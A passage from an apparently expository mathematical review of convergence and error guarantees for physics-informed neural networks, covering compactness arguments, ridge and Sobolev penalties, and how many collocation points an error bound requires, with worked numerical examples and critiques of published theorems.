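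A generous limit can still admit a wrong function whose loss is tiny when there are too few collocation points. For example, the functions on the unit interval that start at 1, with slopes of at most 300 and second derivatives of at most 70,000, form a relatively compact class in the norm that the running example needs. This class contains 1 − tanh(300t), which is badly wrong but has a loss of 2 × 10⁻¹³ at 30 collocation points. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, its loss is about 154. The theorems guarantee that enough points will rule out such a function, but they do not give the number needed.

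Compactness arguments also don't establish how small the residual has to be. For the steady Burgers equation with viscosity 0.01, the correct layer and the displaced layer both have a slope of about 50, so no reasonable limit on derivatives excludes the displaced layer while allowing the correct one. In a relatively compact class, a sequence whose loss tends to zero must still converge to the correct layer, but the losses of the two layers differ by far less than rounding error.

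The heat equation run backwards is a more extreme example. Suppose again that the error in the initial temperature is a single wave whose slope is at most 1. These errors form a relatively compact set, so the initial error must tend to zero as the mismatch at the final time does. But to guarantee an initial error of at most 0.01, the final mismatch would have to be smaller than 10⁻⁴²⁵⁸. Compactness is enough to prove convergence, but a useful error bound needs a stability estimate with a moderate constant.

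### Networks of a fixed size

The simplest relatively compact class consists of all networks with a given architecture, a smooth activation function and weights no larger than some bound. The allowed weights form a closed box, which is compact. The network and its derivatives depend continuously on the weights, and continuous maps take compact sets to compact sets, so the class is compact however many derivatives the norm includes.

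Modest weights can still produce very steep functions. A network with three layers of one unit each, activation max(0, t)², weights of 2 and no biases equals 16,384x⁸ for x between 0 and 1. At x = 1, its slope is 131,072 and its second derivative is 917,504. The recursive formula of Mukherjee and colleagues gives exactly these two values as upper bounds, so in this case it does not overestimate how steep functions in the class can be.

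A more basic drawback of a fixed size is that the training error can tend to zero only if the true solution is itself a network of that size. This is because the class is closed, so it contains the limit of any sequence of its networks whose training error vanishes. In the running example, no tanh network equals the true solution e^(−t). If one did between 0 and 1, the two would agree for all real t, because both are analytic. But the output of a tanh network stays bounded, while e^(−t) grows without limit as t tends to −∞. The training error therefore cannot tend to zero as the number of points grows, and the convergence theorems hold only vacuously.

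For compactness theorems to be useful here, the networks must be allowed to grow while their derivatives stay within a common bound. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos rely on a classical result that a network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives together. Networks that approximate the solution in this way have derivatives only slightly larger than the solution's, so sequences with a common bound exist. It is not known whether training finds such networks.

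For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, the slope is at most the sum, over all units, of the absolute value of the input weight times the output weight. Keeping this sum bounded is enough to bound the slope, even as the width grows.

### What happens to steepness as networks widen

Mukherjee and colleagues checked the assumption for extreme learning machines applied to the heat equation in three space dimensions. These networks have one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training only fits the output weights, by linear least squares. The study used the product of the norm of the output weights and the norm of the hidden weights as an upper bound on steepness.

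| Width | Steepness bound, 3,000 points | Largest error, 3,000 points | Steepness bound, 30,000 points | Largest error, 30,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5,357 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,901 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,600 | 720 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 582 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3,200 | 321 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 304 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6,400 | 204 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 198 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The bound falls each time the width doubles, even though the norm of the hidden weights rises. This is consistent with the networks sharing a common limit, but results at four widths cannot establish a limit for all widths. Mukherjee and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

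The bounds in the table are also far above the actual steepness. The exact solution is a product of three sine waves that decays over time, and its slope never exceeds π. The bounds are about 60 to 1,700 times larger than that. Setting L_max to 10, a sensible value for this solution, would heavily penalise all eight networks even though their errors are tiny.

The heat equation contains second derivatives, so the theory requires a bound on third derivatives, which the table does not give. The omission may not matter much for these networks. Each differentiation multiplies every unit's contribution by one more of its hidden weights, so if the random weights stay within a fixed range, the third derivatives are at most a fixed multiple of the tabulated bound. This is not guaranteed for an ordinary PINN, because training also adjusts its hidden weights and can make them large.

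### Bounded Sobolev norms

One can also limit a class by bounding a Sobolev norm. By the Rellich–Kondrachov theorem, a set of functions with bounded H¹ norm on a bounded domain with a reasonable boundary is relatively compact in L². More generally, a bound on s derivatives gives compactness in a norm with fewer than s. This works because only finitely many frequencies matter at any given accuracy. If a·sin(kx) has a bounded H¹ norm, the product a·k is bounded, so high-frequency waves must have small amplitude.

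Katende (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Stability and Consistency Guarantees for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applies this theorem to linear elliptic equations, such as Poisson's equation. Suppose the networks have a bounded Hˢ norm, with s greater than half the dimension d, and the sum of their squared residuals over an increasingly dense set of points tends to zero. According to Theorem 5 of the paper, a subsequence of the networks then converges to the solution in L².

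The condition on s is too weak. It guarantees that the functions are continuous, but the residual contains second derivatives, so it can be zero at the points and still be far from zero between them. Consider −u″ = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, whose solution is zero. Let wₙ satisfy −wₙ″ = fₙ and the same end conditions. Its residual is zero at the points 0, 1/n, …, 1. Its H² norm is below 1.1 for every n, and s = 2 is well above the required 1/2. Yet wₙ approaches the parabola x(1 − x)/2, which reaches 1/8 in the middle.

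The gap in the proof is its first step, which infers that a residual that vanishes at the points also vanishes when averaged over the domain. This inference is valid if s exceeds d/2 + 2, because a bound on the Hˢ norm then makes the second derivatives equicontinuous. This requires three derivatives in one dimension and four in three dimensions. A bound with s = 3 rules out the example, because the L² norm of the third derivative of wₙ grows without limit.

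### Earlier proofs of convergence

Several earlier papers contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that their results establish "for the first time" a direct theoretical link between residual-based training and solution error.

Eight years earlier, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos published a convergence theorem based on compactness. It covers a class of nonlinear equations resembling the heat equation, with zero boundary values and limits on how fast the nonlinear terms can grow. If the loss tends to zero and the networks stay bounded in L², the networks converge to the solution in every Lᵖ norm with p below 2. If the networks are also uniformly bounded and equicontinuous, they converge uniformly. Their proof of uniform convergence uses the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem.

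In the main part of the theorem, compactness comes from the equation, not from an assumption about the networks. A network with a small residual exactly solves the same equation with a small extra source. Diffusion smooths the solutions of such equations, so the same bound holds for the gradients of every network in the sequence. This makes the sequence relatively compact in L², up to a boundary error that vanishes. The limit satisfies the weak form of the equation, which is obtained by multiplying by a smooth test function and integrating by parts. Because the solution is unique, the limit must be that solution.

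The weak form also avoids the trouble with differentiation, because integration by parts moves derivatives onto the test function and the proof no longer needs the networks' highest derivatives to converge. This works because the theorem defines the loss as an integral over the whole domain, so the theorem proves only the second step.

Another earlier result accounts for the collocation points. In 2020, Shin, Darbon and Karniadakis proved that, for linear second-order elliptic and parabolic equations, networks minimising a suitably regularised loss converge uniformly to the solution as the number of training points grows. *A rate of convergence of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2021) studies the rate of convergence for the elliptic case, and *Convergence of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Fully Nonlinear PDE's* (2025) addresses a harder class of equations. De Ryck and Mishra's 2024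 review has separate chapters on stability and generalisation. The related-work section of the 2026 paper cites Mishra and Molinaro's error estimates and a 2023 method for computing error bounds from residuals.

The 2026 paper contributes a more general formulation than the earlier theorems, each of which depends on the structure of a particular family of equations. The paper's definition of sound approximation applies to any equation with a unique solution, and one compactness argument covers losses based on the largest residual, the mean-square residual or residuals at random points. However, the user has to ensure that the set of allowed functions is compact in a norm strong enough to handle the equation's derivatives.

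## Adding penalties to training so that the assumptions hold

Mukherjee and colleagues limit the steepness of the networks by adding a term to the training loss. Doumèche and colleagues start by adding a simpler term, the ridge penalty, which is standard in machine learning. It is μ‖θ‖², where θ is the list of all the network's weights and biases, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and μ is a positive number that the user chooses.

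Small weights keep a network's derivatives small. By the chain rule, the slope of a network with H hidden layers is a product of H + 1 weight matrices and some slopes of tanh, which never exceed 1. The slope can therefore grow like the (H + 1)th power of the weights, but no faster. Proposition 4.2 extends this to higher derivatives. The network and its derivatives up to order K never exceed

C · (1 + ‖θ‖)^(HK) · ‖θ‖

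in absolute value, where C depends on K, H and the width of the layers but not on the weights.

Theorem 4.6 uses this bound to justify the first step, from training loss to residual norm. Let n be the number of random points in the domain or on the boundary, whichever is smaller. A network whose weights are all zero has a fixed loss C₀ and no penalty, so the minimum penalised loss is at most C₀. The network that reaches this minimum therefore has a penalty μ‖θ‖² of at most C₀, and ‖θ‖² is at most C₀/μ. If μ shrinks slowly enough as n grows, the weights can grow only slowly, and so can the residual. The error from sampling the residual at n points is roughly proportional to the largest squared residual divided by √n, so it tends to zero. The loss over the whole domain then tends to the smallest value that a network of that size can reach.

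By Theorem 4.7, if the network's width then also grows, the loss tends to the smallest value that any smooth function can reach. This value is zero if the equation has a smooth solution. Both theorems cover nonlinear equations as long as each term is a product of the unknown function and its derivatives, possibly with a smooth coefficient.

### How large the ridge penalty has to be

The theorems set μ = n^(−κ), with

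κ = 1 / (12 + 4H(1 + (2 + H)q)).

The number q measures how complicated the equation is. Each factor in a term counts as one plus the order of its derivative, and q is the largest total for any term. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the viscous term contains a second derivative, which counts as three. Another term multiplies a velocity, which counts as one, by a first derivative, which counts as two, so its total is also three. Therefore q = 3, and with two hidden layers κ = 1/(12 + 8 × 13) = 1/116.

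At n = 10,000, this gives a penalty weight of 0.92. Doumèche and colleagues also used 10,000 points and two hidden layers in their own experiment, but they set μ = n^(−1/2), or 0.01.

A penalty weight near 1 can ruin the solution. For the running example, y′ + y = 0 with y(0) = 1, q is 2 and the formula gives μ = 0.90 at 10,000 points. Any tanh network that outputs 1 at t = 0 has squared weights that sum to at least 1, so even a perfect solution would have a penalty of at least 0.90. A network that outputs the constant 0.35 needs only one nonzero parameter. If the initial mismatch has a weight of 1 in the loss, this network's total loss, including the penalty, is 0.65. The minimiser's total can be no higher, so its value at t = 0 must be 0.84 or lower instead of 1.

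But the theorem also allows a weight 100 times smaller than 0.92. Multiplying an equation by 10 and its boundary weight by 100 leaves the solution unchanged and makes the loss 100 times larger, so the same ridge penalty matters 100 times less. The theorem covers this rescaled problem too, so it allows a penalty weight of 0.01 × n^(−1/116) in the original problem. At 10,000 points this is 0.0092, which is close to the value in the experiment.

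The theorem does restrict how fast the penalty may shrink as the number of points n grows. Going from 10,000 points to a million lowers n^(−1/116), the theorem's rate, by 4 per cent, but lowers n^(−1/2) by a factor of ten. Halving the penalty at the theorem's rate would require 8 × 10³⁴ times as many points.

The exponent 1/116 is probably much smaller than necessary. For a linear second-order equation and two hidden layers, the squared residual grows at most like the tenth power of ‖θ‖, which is n^(5κ). By the finite-list argument from the compactness proofs, the sampling error is then about n^(5κ − 1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, so it vanishes for any κ below 1/10. This kind of proof still fails at κ = 1/2, where μ shrinks like n^(−1/2), because the worst-case residual grows too fast. In their experiment, Doumèche and colleagues monitored the gap between the training loss and the loss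 over the whole domain. That check gives better evidence than the theorem does that their network did not overfit.

Weight penalties help in practice, as Andersen and Matsubara found on the convection equation. A penalty can also raise the minimum of the objective, and this rise is easier to bound for networks with random hidden weights, whose output weights are found by linear least squares. *Adaptive-Distribution Randomized Neural Networks for PDEs* (2026) shows that a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² on the output weights w raises the minimum by at most μ/2 times the squared norm of the output weights found without the penalty. It also proves that a single bound on those weights holds for all the hidden-weight distributions it considers. An ordinary PINN may have no such bound, because its unpenalised loss may approach its infimum only as the weights tend to infinity.

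### Why a small residual norm needs a second penalty

Theorems 4.6 and 4.7 concern the loss over the whole domain, not the solution error. For x·u′ = 0 with u(1) = 1, the loss of the candidates tanh(px) tends to zero as p grows, but their error stays near 2. The ridge penalty happens to favour the correct solution for this equation, which is the constant 1. That constant needs only a single bias equal to 1, whereas tanh(px) needs large weights.

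The preference works against the user when the true solution is the one with large weights. Consider

x·u′ = 1000x·sech²(1000x), with u(1) = 1.

The solution is now tanh(1000x), to within rounding. The constant 1 is wrong by 2 on almost the whole left half of the interval, but its mean squared residual is only 0.0002. With μ = 0.01, its penalised loss is about 0.01. A network with two hidden layers and a slope of 1,000 must have squared weights that sum to at least 300, so its penalty is at least 3. With the ridge penalty, the constant has a lower loss than any such network unless μ is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

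Doumèche and colleagues therefore add a Sobolev penalty, ν‖u‖², which makes the loss coercive. The norm includes the network and all its derivatives up to order m + 1, which must exceed both the order of the equation and half the dimension of the domain. The second condition ensures that functions with a finite norm are continuous, so their values at measured points are well defined.

For a linear equation, the penalised loss J (with integrals in place of sample averages) is also a quadratic function of u. Proposition 5.6 proves that it has exactly one minimiser, û. Along any straight line through û, J is a parabola with its lowest point at û, and the penalty alone makes it curve upwards. It follows that, for every candidate u,

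J(u) − J(û) ≥ ν‖u − û‖².

If ν = 10⁻⁴, a candidate whose penalised loss is within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum is therefore within 0.1 of the minimiser û in the Sobolev norm, even if the equation has no stability estimate of its own. However, û is not the solution of the equation, because the penalty pulls it towards smoother functions.

By Theorem 5.7, the trained networks converge to û. By Theorem 5.8, û converges to the true solution u* as ν tends to zero, provided that u* is unique and has a finite Sobolev norm. The true solution has no residual, so J(u*) is just its penalty, ν‖u*‖². Since J(û) can't be larger, the squared residual norm of û is at most ν‖u*‖², and the Sobolev norm of û is at most that of u*. As ν shrinks, the functions û therefore stay in a relatively compact set while their residuals vanish, so by the compactness argument they converge to u*, along with their derivatives up to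 order m.

The ridge penalty has to stay in the loss because the Sobolev penalty, like the residual, is averaged over collocation points in training, and a network can make it small at those points and large elsewhere. Doumèche's thesis, *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), gives this reason for keeping both penalties. Theorem 5.7 uses the same formula for κ as before, with m + 2 in place of q.

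### The order of the limits

Theorem 5.8 takes four limits in a fixed order. First, the optimiser reaches the lowest penalised loss for a given network, set of points and ν. Then the number of points tends to infinity while the ridge penalty shrinks. Next, the width of the network tends to infinity, and finally ν tends to zero.

Changing the order of limits can change the result. For example, the fraction D/(D + n), where D is the width of a network and n is the number of points, tends to 0 if n grows first and to 1 if D grows first. A user who stays at 10,000 points and keeps widening the network takes the limits in the order that the theorem does not cover. A wider network has more freedom to fit each point separately, and the constant C in Proposition 4.2 grows with the width.

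Reducing ν too early is also a problem. With ν = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴, a candidate within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum might be 1 away from û instead of 0.1. The theorem guarantees that some combination of points, width and ν gives any desired accuracy, but it doesn't give a formula for choosing them together.

The first limit also assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) removes this assumption for networks in the limit of infinite width, by proving that the loss tends to zero under a class of optimisers that use curvature. It needs no Sobolev penalty, which would only add bias, because it considers linear equations with a stability estimate. This estimate guarantees that the solution and its first derivatives converge as the residual norm tends to zero.

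### An experiment with an imperfect equation

Doumèche and colleagues tested both penalties together on a problem that combines measurements with an equation that is slightly wrong. The function to recover was

u*(x, t) = e^(t−x) + 0.1·cos(2πx), for x and t between 0 and 1.

The network was trained to satisfy the advection equation, uₓ + uₜ = 0, with starting and boundary values that match e^(t−x). The equation therefore accounts for the exponential but not the cosine. The network could learn about the cosine only from n measurements at random points in the first half of the time interval. These measurements had random noise of typical size 0.1, as large as the cosine itself.

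The network had two hidden layers of 100 units. The researchers used 10,000 points in the domain and 10,000 for the starting and boundary values, and they varied n from 10 to 1,000. They measured the mean squared error over the first half of the time interval, where the measurements were. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gave

ln(error) = −0.69·ln(n) − 3.76.

On this line, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls from about 0.07 with 10 measurements to 0.014 with 1,000. The exact solution of the advection equation, which ignores the cosine, has a typical error of 0.07. The network is more accurate than that solution when trained on more than 17 measurements.

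The measured slope of −0.69 agrees with Theorem 5.13, which predicts a slope of about −0.5 or steeper for problems of this type. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning as a Kernel Method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024), allows a closer comparison. It shows that, for linear equations, the penalised problem is a form of kernel regression, a classical statistical method with known convergence rates. It also proves that the error falls at least as fast as the best possible rate for functions of a given smoothness, and faster if the equation is accurate enough. For functions of two variables with two square-integrable derivatives, that best possible rate gives a slope of −2/3. The measured slope is too close to this to be evidence that the equation made the error fall at a faster rate, although the equation may still have lowered the error at every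 n.

The theorem also predicts that the network violates the equation no more than u* does, at least for large n. Because of the cosine, u* has a combined squared residual and boundary mismatch of about 0.2, and the networks stayed below this value.

The experiment is less informative about solving an equation without data. Because n is the number of measurements, not collocation points, the slope of −0.69 does not show how fast a PINN improves with more collocation points. Doumèche and colleagues noticed that the Sobolev penalty had flattened the solution somewhat in the second half of the time interval, where only the equation and the penalties guided the network.

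### The bias towards smooth solutions

This flattening is easy to calculate for −u″ + u = f on a circle of length 2π. The equation is of second order, so the penalty has to include third derivatives. If the true solution is a wave sin(kx), the minimiser of the penalised loss is the same wave multiplied by

1 / (1 + ν(1 + k⁴)/(1 + k²)).

With ν = 0.001, a wave loses 0.1 per cent of its height for k = 1, 9 per cent for k = 10, 47 per cent for k = 30 and 91 per cent for k = 100. The penalty removes fine detail in the same way that blurring an image does.

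Sharp fronts consist largely of such fine detail. In the steady Burgers problem with viscosity 0.01, the mean square of the solution's third derivative is about 480 million. If the boundary mismatch has a weight of 1, the zero function has a lower penalised loss than the correct solution for any ν above about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A true shock is a jump, whose Sobolev norm is infinite, so Theorem 5.8 does not apply to it. The review *Challenges and Advancements in Modeling Shock Fronts with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) finds that PINNs already tend to smear shocks, whereas classical numerical methods more often oscillate near them. A smoothness penalty would probably worsen the smearing.

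*SDF-Aware Weighting* (2026) measured a similar bias from a different penalty. Its networks track a moving surface as the points where a function is zero, and the penalty pushes the length of that function's gradient towards 1, which is correct if the function is the distance to the surface. A suitable weight made training much more reliable. On one smooth-sphere benchmark, results at small weights varied between runs by more than half the average error, and the best weight reduced this variation more than tenfold. But on two other benchmarks, where the exact solution is not a distance function, the weight that was best for the spheres was among the worst. On one of them, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the error in the enclosed volume from 1.3 to 18 per cent. The right weight for a penalty therefore depends on properties of the solution that the user may not know in advance.

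### Penalising derivatives of the residual instead

"Sobolev training" usually refers to a different penalty. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) defines it as adding the squared derivatives of the residual, rather than those of the network, to the loss. The gradient penalty of Andersen and Matsubara is the first-order version. The true solution has zero residual everywhere, so this kind of penalty does not move the minimiser away from it.

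Such a penalty can also help with the second step. For x·u′ = 0, the residual R is zero at x = 0, so |R(x)| is at most √|x| times the L² norm of R′. Dividing by |x| bounds the slope u′, and integrating that bound from −1 to 1 shows that u changes by at most four times the L² norm of R′. Together with the condition at x = 1, this gives a stability estimate. No such estimate holds for this equation if one measures only R. But the penalty cannot help if a wrong function has zero residual, as when an equation has several solutions.

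Both kinds of penalty require extra derivatives. In a two-dimensional test with 1,000 passes of the optimiser, *Enriching continuous Lagrange finite element approximation spaces using neural networks* (2025) reports that Sobolev training took 79 seconds and standard training took 38. The source term in the equation must also be differentiable. The penalty on the network itself takes a lot of computation as the dimension grows. For the heat equation in three space dimensions and time, this penalty includes 34 different derivatives at every point, while the equation contains four.

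### Nonlinear equations

Theorems 5.7 and 5.8 cover only linear equations. When the equation is nonlinear, the penalised loss is no longer a parabola along every line, and it may have several minimisers. Part of the argument still appears to carry over. If the equation has exactly one solution and the penalty includes enough derivatives, every minimiser still has a Sobolev norm no larger than that of the solution, and its residual still vanishes as ν tends to zero. Compactness would then imply that the minimisers converge to the solution, even if û is not unique. Doumèche and colleagues do not state such a theorem, and it would not cover an optimiser that gets stuck away from the minimum, which is a greater risk when the loss is not convex even as a function of u.

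*Deep-Learning Solvers and Surrogates for Infinity and p-Laplace Problems* (2026) describes nonlinear equations as significantly harder to analyze than linear ones. The p-Laplace equation resembles steady heat flow in a material whose conductivity depends on the temperature gradient. For p above 2, the conductivity drops to zero where the gradient does. The paper proves that PINNs converge for this equation under assumptions that its own training procedure does not enforce. A Sobolev penalty could enforce a bound on derivatives, but solutions of this equation can have limited smoothness, especially for large p. If the true solution's Sobolev norm is infinite, the bound ‖û‖ ≤ ‖u*‖ does not limit ‖û‖, and the compactness argument fails.

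## How many sample points a guarantee needs

The convergence proofs show that enough collocation points will reveal an inaccurate network, but not how many points are enough. To calculate that number, we need to know how fast the residual can change between points.

Suppose the residual R has Lipschitz constant L, which means that its values at two locations never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Let δ be the fill distance. Any location x then has a collocation point a within δ of it, so

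|R(x)| ≤ |R(a)| + |R(x) − R(a)| ≤ maxₖ |R(aₖ)| + L·δ.

The residual anywhere is therefore at most its largest value at the points plus L·δ. If L = 300 and L·δ may add at most 0.001, then δ can be at most 0.001/300, or about 3.3 millionths. The best way to place n points on the unit interval is to put one in the middle of each of n equal pieces. That gives a fill distance of 1/(2n), so the guarantee needs 150,000 points.

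In a unit cube, the same spacing along each axis takes 150,000³ points, or about 3 × 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a billion points per second would need 39 days. Distance here means the largest difference in any coordinate. With straight-line distance, a cubic grid needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ points. Random points leave larger gaps than a grid, so covering the unit interval equally well would typically take about 2.2 million of them instead of 150,000.

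If we know only L, the bound cannot be improved. A residual equal to L times the distance to the nearest collocation point is zero at every collocation point and reaches L·δ between them. A bound on the residual's second derivative can greatly reduce the number of points needed. If the second derivative never exceeds K in absolute value, then between two neighbouring points a distance h apart, the residual stays within Kh²/8 of the straight line joining its values at those points. With K = 90,000 and the same tolerance, about 3,400 points are enough in one dimension.

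For Tahimi's network, these guarantees give a bound well above the measured error. With 30 collocation points, some location is at least 1/60 from the nearest point. Even if the slope of the residual never exceeded 1, the term L·δ would allow a residual of 0.017 between the points. Multiplying this by the stability constant of 0.63 gives an error bound of about 0.01, roughly twenty times the largest error Tahimi measured.

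### Which function has to vary slowly

Theorem 4 of Mukherjee and colleagues combines this argument with a stability estimate. Suppose that the equation has a stability constant C₀ in the uniform norm and that the networks belong to a compact class. According to the theorem, the error of every network f in the class is at most

C · ( maxₖ |R(aₖ)| + ω(δ) ),

where ω(δ) is the most that any network in the class can change over a distance δ, and C depends only on C₀ and the class.

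But the derivation above used the variation of the residual, not the network. The difference matters for the earlier candidates ûₙ for u′ = 0, which have zero residual at the points 0, 1/n, …, 1 but an error that approaches 1. Together with their limit, they form a compact class in the uniform norm, and the stability estimate holds with C₀ = 1. No candidate has a slope above 1, so ω(δ) is at most δ, which is 1/(2n) for these points. The theorem as stated therefore bounds the error by C/(2n). For this bound to hold, C would have to be about 40 for n = 20 and 2,000 for n = 1,000, so it cannot depend only on C₀ and the class.

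Partway through, the published proof redefines ω as the most that any *residual* in the class can change over a distance δ. It justifies this by assuming that the residual depends continuously on the network. The theorem's statement omits this condition, which fails for the candidates ûₙ. With the new definition and this condition, the proof works, and C is C₀.

The correction can greatly increase the number of points. In the running example the residual is ŷ′ + ŷ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest second derivative of ŷ plus its largest slope. For the class considered earlier, with slopes of at most 300 and second derivatives of at most 70,000, the bound is 70,300. For a tolerance of 0.001, a calculation based on the network's slope would give 150,000 points, whereas one based on the residual gives 35 million. Mukherjee and colleagues do use the Lipschitz constant of the residual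 in a later remark on initial value problems. They also note that a verified bound on the residual over the whole domain removes the sampling term.

### Bounding the average residual

Many equations have a stability estimate in the L² norm, which bounds the solution's error in terms of the average squared residual. The collocation points then approximate an integral, and numerical analysts have long studied the error of such approximations, called quadrature error. Mishra and Molinaro (2020) base their bound on this idea in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks*.

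They assume that a weighted sum over N points differs from the integral by at most C_q·N^(−α). For the squared residual this gives

∫ R² ≤ (training loss) + C_q · N^(−α).

Taking square roots and applying a stability estimate with constant C_s gives

solution error ≤ C_s · ( √(training loss) + √C_q · N^(−α/2) ).

The exponent α depends on the number of dimensions, including time. Mishra and Molinaro recommend grid-based rules up to dimension 4, where α depends on how smooth the residual is. For dimensions up to about 20, they recommend evenly spread "low-discrepancy" sequences, whose quadrature error is proportional to (ln N)^d/N. In higher dimensions they use random points, for which α = 1/2. The sampling term in the error then falls like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many points.

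For N points in d dimensions, the formula for low-discrepancy sequences, (ln N)^d/N, gives a weak guarantee when d is large unless N is very large too. In ten dimensions with a million points, it is about 250,000, and it drops below the rate for random points, 1/√N, only when N exceeds about 10³⁹. In practice, these sequences often do much better than the formula guarantees.

A more serious objection is that C_q depends on the derivatives of the squared residual, and hence on the trained network. In the running example with 30 points, the candidate 1 − tanh(300t) has a training loss of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while the integral of its squared residual is about 199. The inequality still holds, but only because C_q is enormous. If the trained network became steeper with each increase in N, C_q could grow fast enough to cancel the factor N^(−α), and the bound would never shrink. The stability constant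 can also depend on the network and on the unknown solution.

Mishra and Molinaro list control of these constants as a condition for a small error, along with a low training loss, enough sample points and a stable equation. Their bound explains what makes a trained network accurate, but to get a numerical error bound from it, the user must calculate the constants for that network or limit them in advance.

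### Random points and bounded weights

De Ryck and Mishra (2021), in *Error analysis for physics informed neural networks (PINNs) approximating Kolmogorov PDEs*, take the second option. They criticise the earlier quadrature assumptions as too strict, particularly because those assumptions do not cover random training points unless the user also draws a separate validation set.

Their Theorem 4.2 covers such points by limiting the size of the network's parameters. Suppose a network has k parameters, each between −a and a, and the squared residual never exceeds c. Suppose also that changing every parameter by at most r changes the loss by at most Λr, both at the sample points and over the whole domain. The proof uses the same finite-list argument as the compactness theorem for random points, and also shows that a list of (2aΛ/ε²)ᵏ networks is enough.

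With M random points, the residual norm is then at most ε larger than the square root of the training loss, with probability at least 1 − η, provided that

M ≥ (c²/(2ε⁴)) · ( k·ln(2aΛ/ε²) + ln(1/η) ).

(The proof allows an error of ε² once for the sampling and again for the distance to the list, so the correct number is about four times larger. This does not affect how it scales.)

For a network with 1,000 parameters and a = 10, Λ = 10⁶, c = 1 and ε = η = 0.01, the formula gives 1.3 × 10¹² points. That is a lot for a one-dimensional problem, but the number of points depends on the dimension d only through the size of the network, c and Λ. The grid needed for the uniform norm grows like 150,000^d.

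De Ryck and Mishra use this to study Kolmogorov equations, a family of linear equations that includes the heat equation and the Black–Scholes equation for option prices. In the Black–Scholes equation, the dimension is the number of underlying stocks, which can run into the hundreds. They prove that, for networks of a given size, the number of random points needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. They also construct networks with a small residual, and the size of these networks grows polynomially too if the equation's coefficients are constant and small networks can approximate the initial data and certain derivatives of it. An L² stability estimate then bounds the mean squared error, averaged over the random choice of points.

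Polynomial growth can still mean very large numbers. In the construction, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of units by more than 8,000. For the heat equation in one space dimension, with two hidden layers of 20 units and no weight above 1, the paper's formula gives a bound on the squared residual of c ≈ 4 × 10¹¹. At ε = 0.01, about 6 × 10³⁷ points then suffice. The paper describes this value of c as probably a large overestimate and suggests replacing it with the largest squared residual found among randomly chosen parameters and locations. This replacement is more realistic, but it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

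The stability estimate still includes a factor that depends on the trained network. This factor measures the gradient of the error on the boundary, which involves both the network and the unknown solution, and it has to be evaluated for each network.

### When the training loss is close to zero

The factor 1/ε⁴ is larger than necessary when the training loss is tiny. Suppose the true mean squared residual of one fixed network is at least ε². The squared residual is never negative, so its sample average can be close to zero only if nearly all the points miss the places where it is large. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability that the average over M random points is less than half the true average is at most exp(−Mε²/(8c)). The required number of points then grows roughly like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. In the example with 1,000 parameters, it falls from about a trillion to about two billion.

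*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* describes a general version of this improvement, called "fast rates", which requires conditions on the variance of the loss and the complexity of the networks. The survey splits the error of a trained network into three parts. The approximation error comes from the limits of the network class, the statistical error comes from using finitely many samples, and the optimisation error is the amount by which training misses the lowest possible loss.

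Its main example of a fast rate is for regression, where a network learns an unknown function from n noisy values. If the function has smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives) in d dimensions, the expected squared error falls like

n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes bounded noise, a network whose size suits n, and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum. With β = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the squared error takes 67 million times as many samples. Smoothness alone therefore does not make high-dimensional problems manageable. De Ryck and Mishra avoid this growth because the special structure of Kolmogorov equations lets them use networks of moderate size.

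Exact minimisation is a strong assumption for PINNs, because their training often stalls. The survey also presents analyses that include the optimiser. One of them covers the Deep Ritz Method, which minimises the energy of a physical system instead of the residual of its equation. Its guarantee is specific to projected gradient descent and to networks made of many small subnetworks in parallel.

### The data must be smooth too

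So far, the assumptions have mostly concerned the network. But for an equation such as −u″ = f, the residual is −û″ − f, which can vary quickly because f can. As Bonito, DeVore and colleagues (2024) explain in *Convergence and error control of consistent PINNs for elliptic PDEs*, a collocation method uses only the values of f and of the boundary data at finitely many points, so it can guarantee nothing without a further assumption about the data. They call this a model class assumption.

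The earlier problem −u″ = fₙ, with u = 0 at both ends of the unit interval, shows why. A method that reads f only at the points 0, 1/n, …, 1 gets the same values for fₙ as for zero, so it must return the same answer for both. For large n, the two solutions differ by about 1/8 at the midpoint, so the answer is wrong by at least about 1/16 for one of them, regardless of how smooth the network is or how good the optimiser is.

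If f has a known Lipschitz constant L, the same argument shows how many points any method needs. Let f be L times the distance to the nearest of m evenly spaced points. Both f and −f are zero at the points, and their average size is L/(4m), so their solutions are about L/(32m) and −L/(32m) in the middle. Every method therefore has an error of at least L/(32m) on one of them. Replacing f by its value at the nearest point and solving the resulting equation exactly gives an error of at most L/(16m). For L = 300 and an error of 0.001, every method needs at least about 9,400 points, and 18,750 are enough. The fill-distance argument also gives 18,750 for this error, so its count here is at most twice the number necessary.

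Smoother data need fewer points. If f has s bounded derivatives in d dimensions, a bump that vanishes at the neighbouring sample points can have a height of order m^(−s/d), where m is the number of points. If all the bumps have the same sign, their effects on the solution add up, so the best possible error also falls like m^(−s/d). The table shows how many times more points each further decimal digit of accuracy requires.

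| Bounded derivatives of f | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
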